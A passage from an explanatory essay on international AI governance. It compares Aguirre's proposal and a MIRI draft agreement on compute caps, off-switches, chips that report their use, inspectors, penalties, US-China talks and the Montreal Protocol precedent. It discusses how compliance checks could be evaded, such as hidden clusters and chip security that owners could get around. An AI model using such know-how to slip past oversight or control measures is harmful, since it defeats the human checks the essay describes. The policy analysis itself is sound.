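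Below the caps, Aguirre relies on liability and licences. The developer of a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the developer had been careful. Executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Ordinary fault-based liability would apply instead if the developer convinced an agency or an accredited auditor that its system was weak, narrow or passive.

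A general oracle with expert abilities would fall into a middle tier. Its developer would register the training with a national authority, then pass independent audits and show that the risk of major harm was low enough before releasing it. The developer of an equally capable agent would need approval for its safety plan before training began, and would have to guarantee, among other things, that nobody could remove the off-switch.

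These rules favour oracles, and they also cover scaffolds. Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it has very little ability to act "even under modest modification", so a chat model that becomes an agent when a customer adds a short program would fail. Aguirre gave GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an example of a system without strong autonomy, but today's leading models can do hours of work in a suitable scaffold. Most oracles built from them therefore wouldn't qualify as passive unless regulators accepted limits on customers' access as part of the design.

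### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone could train smaller models freely. Existing models would stay in use, but further training of each would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

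They would also ban some research, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^27 FLOP to reach today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. The largest group of chips that is safe to leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 now to about five after one year and less than one after three.

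| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| New general oracles | Yes, with audits and proof of low risk | Only within the training limit |
| Agents | Yes, with the strictest licences and liability | Existing ones stay in use, and new ones face the same limit as oracles |
| Narrow tools | Yes, with lighter rules | Yes, with possible exemptions from the training limit |
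| Main check on compliance | Chips that report their use and need regular permission to run | Inspectors at declared data centres |
| States that don't join | Lose access to advanced chips | Lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, and risk sabotage or attack if they pursue superintelligence |

Both proposals allow strong tools, but Aguirre's allows much stronger new ones. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* uses "Tool AI" more broadly than Karnofsky did, to mean any AI that stays under human control, including a bidding program that acts by itself. MIRI's draft would let developers ask for exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, but it wouldn't ordinarily let a lab train a new general oracle as large as DeepSeek-R1.

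MIRI's draft would do little for a developer that sells an oracle while its rivals sell agents. The rivals could keep selling the agents they already have. The draft's definition of AI development methods also excludes methods that don't change the model, such as prompting, so customers could probably keep building scaffolds. The oracle's developer would benefit mainly because rivals couldn't extend their lead by training far more powerful agents. Aguirre's liability rules would help this developer more, because they would make its rivals' agents more expensive to sell.

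Scher and colleagues also relied on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models wouldn't greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. OpenAI has since reported success rates on research tasks that make this judgement doubtful. Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI can do a substantial part of AI development, an agreement has to control how people run models as well as how they train them. States that negotiated an agreement now might therefore need the harder kind of inspection even without an oracle rule.

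### How to detect a breach

Aguirre would build most of the checking into the chips. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages. A regulator could require the chip to get new permission after every small amount of work, and could stop it by withholding that permission. The regulator could also locate a chip by timing its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose signed reply arrives within 2 milliseconds of a request must be less than 300 kilometres away. Chips could also be built to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.

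Aguirre says that the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version, but Scher and colleagues think a chip's owner could probably get around today's security features. They rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand a capable state trying to avoid getting caught. Fitting those features to existing chips might take another one to two years.

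Until then, Scher and colleagues propose using inspectors. Within 120 days, states would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could repeat some of the computations a data centre reported to check its reports. This could show that a supposed oracle had produced only text, but not what a customer's program did with the text.

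The lower the limit on training compute, the more a small hidden site matters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days, and the researchers are unsure whether anyone could find a site of that size. The same site would need 32 years to reach Aguirre's cap. His limit is much easier to verify, but it lets developers train with much more compute.

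The draft also makes it difficult to inspect the US and China, the two most important states. After credible evidence of a violation, a state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the agreement's Executive Council approved the inspection by consensus. The US and China would be the council's first members, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, Scher and colleagues' draft lets both countries use their intelligence agencies to check compliance and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

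Military data centres could get less intrusive inspections, although armed forces have some of the strongest reasons to remove human approval. The external audits in the White House Accord wouldn't reassure China much, since American companies would arrange them. But imperfect checks can still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the less time firms can hide their progress, the easier it is for them to hold back together.

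In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that verification research was still at an early stage. They warned that checking compliance would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if AI kept improving before an agreement took effect.

### What happens after a breach

The penalty has to be larger when detection is less likely. Suppose cheating is worth G to a state if it succeeds, and costs it F if other states catch it in time, which happens with probability p. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

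pF > (1 − p)G

If a breach has a 90% chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed a ninth of what the state would gain from it. At 50%, the penalty must exceed the whole gain, and at 10%, nine times the gain. An oracle rule would need very large penalties for secret use inside a company or an army, because outsiders would probably miss most breaches there.

Under MIRI's draft, a state accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand more monitoring, require the state to give up chips or call for sanctions. But here too the US and China could each block decisions against themselves, so the draft lets individual states act without the council. They would normally try measures such as sanctions first, but as a last resort they could sabotage AI projects, seize chips or attack data centres.

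Such threats may be credible against a small state trying to build superintelligence, but they are much less credible against a nuclear power or as a response to a minor violation, such as a company letting an agent post invoices without approval. An agreement on design restrictions would need milder penalties that states were willing to use. Aguirre's chips could provide one, because a regulator could withhold permission from a single data centre for a week.

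No penalty would prevent every breach. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite James Miller's argument that a side losing a war might release a dangerous AI, because even a small chance of rescue would be better than near-certain death.

### What the US and China have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Former US officials thought Washington would also learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities from the talks, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. At their next summit, in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

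In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A warning channel could help each side distinguish an accident from an attack, but it doesn't restrict anyone's designs. One investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that much depends on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

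Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decisions AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. This is close to a shared restriction in an area where human control can be a serious disadvantage.

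But "involved" is a broad term that covers both a commander who approves a type of target before launch and an operator who has two seconds to accept a computer's plan. Neither Bessent's account nor the one from Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions any way to check compliance.

A full treaty seems far off. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Scher and colleagues agree that governments lack the political will to adopt their full draft, and propose building up to it in stages. The first stage is transparency and confidence-building measures, which is roughly what the US and China are discussing.

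### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging precedent for a restriction under competitive pressure. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays. A country that gave them up alone would have raised its manufacturers' costs while foreign rivals went on using them. Members first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

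Affordable substitutes made this much easier. A refrigerator that uses a different gas still keeps food cold, so customers lost little, and some of the largest CFC producers could sell the replacements. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and a fund that helped pay for the change.

The Montreal Protocol put pressure on countries that stayed out by requiring members to stop importing CFCs from them, and later also products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose a non-member exports $60 million of refrigerators a year at a 10% profit, and its manufacturers save $2 million by using CFCs. If members buy half of those exports and the country can't sell them elsewhere, staying out costs it $3 million in profit and saves $2 million. It does better by joining once members buy more than a third of its exports, and each new member raises that share.

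Both AI proposals would similarly restrict trade in chips. A ban on chip sales could be more effective than one on refrigerators, because a country that stays out of the agreement to build agents can't easily build them without chips. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. A ban would affect China less, because it is developing its own chip industry. Bessent said in November that the US would restrict sales of advanced chips to China anyway, so the US would have to offer China more chips as a reward for joining.

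An oracle might not replace an agent as well as the new gases replaced CFCs. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human argues that people could get almost everything they want from AI without AGI. He writes that the world already has nuclear physicists and biologists, and that AI tools can make them much more productive. He accepts that some cures would come later and considers this a real loss, but he thinks people could still build AGI once they knew how to do so safely. Sotala and Yampolskiy were more doubtful, writing that CFCs had reasonable alternatives but that AGI probably has none. They knew of no similarly general technology that people had given up for good.

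How well a restricted design can replace an unrestricted agent depends on the job. For the chemist with the two-year trial, an oracle is a close substitute for an agent. The bookkeeping firm could manage with an agent that asks for approval only before paying new accounts, but with an oracle the clerk would still have to type in every entry. A missile defence system that has to wait for approval may be no substitute for one that acts on its own.

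Members of the Montreal Protocol also faced some uses of CFCs that didn't yet have good substitutes. They let manufacturers keep putting CFCs in asthma inhalers for years and tightened the general limits as substitutes improved. States could start an AI agreement the same way, by requiring human approval for actions such as large payments or changes to a power grid's safety settings, where a short delay usually does little harm. They could extend the requirement to other actions as restricted systems improved.

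Monitoring would be harder than it was for CFCs, because CFCs stay in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, even though countries reported almost no production. Other measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A company or army that secretly ran an agent where a treaty allowed only an oracle would leave no such trace, so other states would have to rely on inspectors, whistleblowers and their own intelligence agencies.
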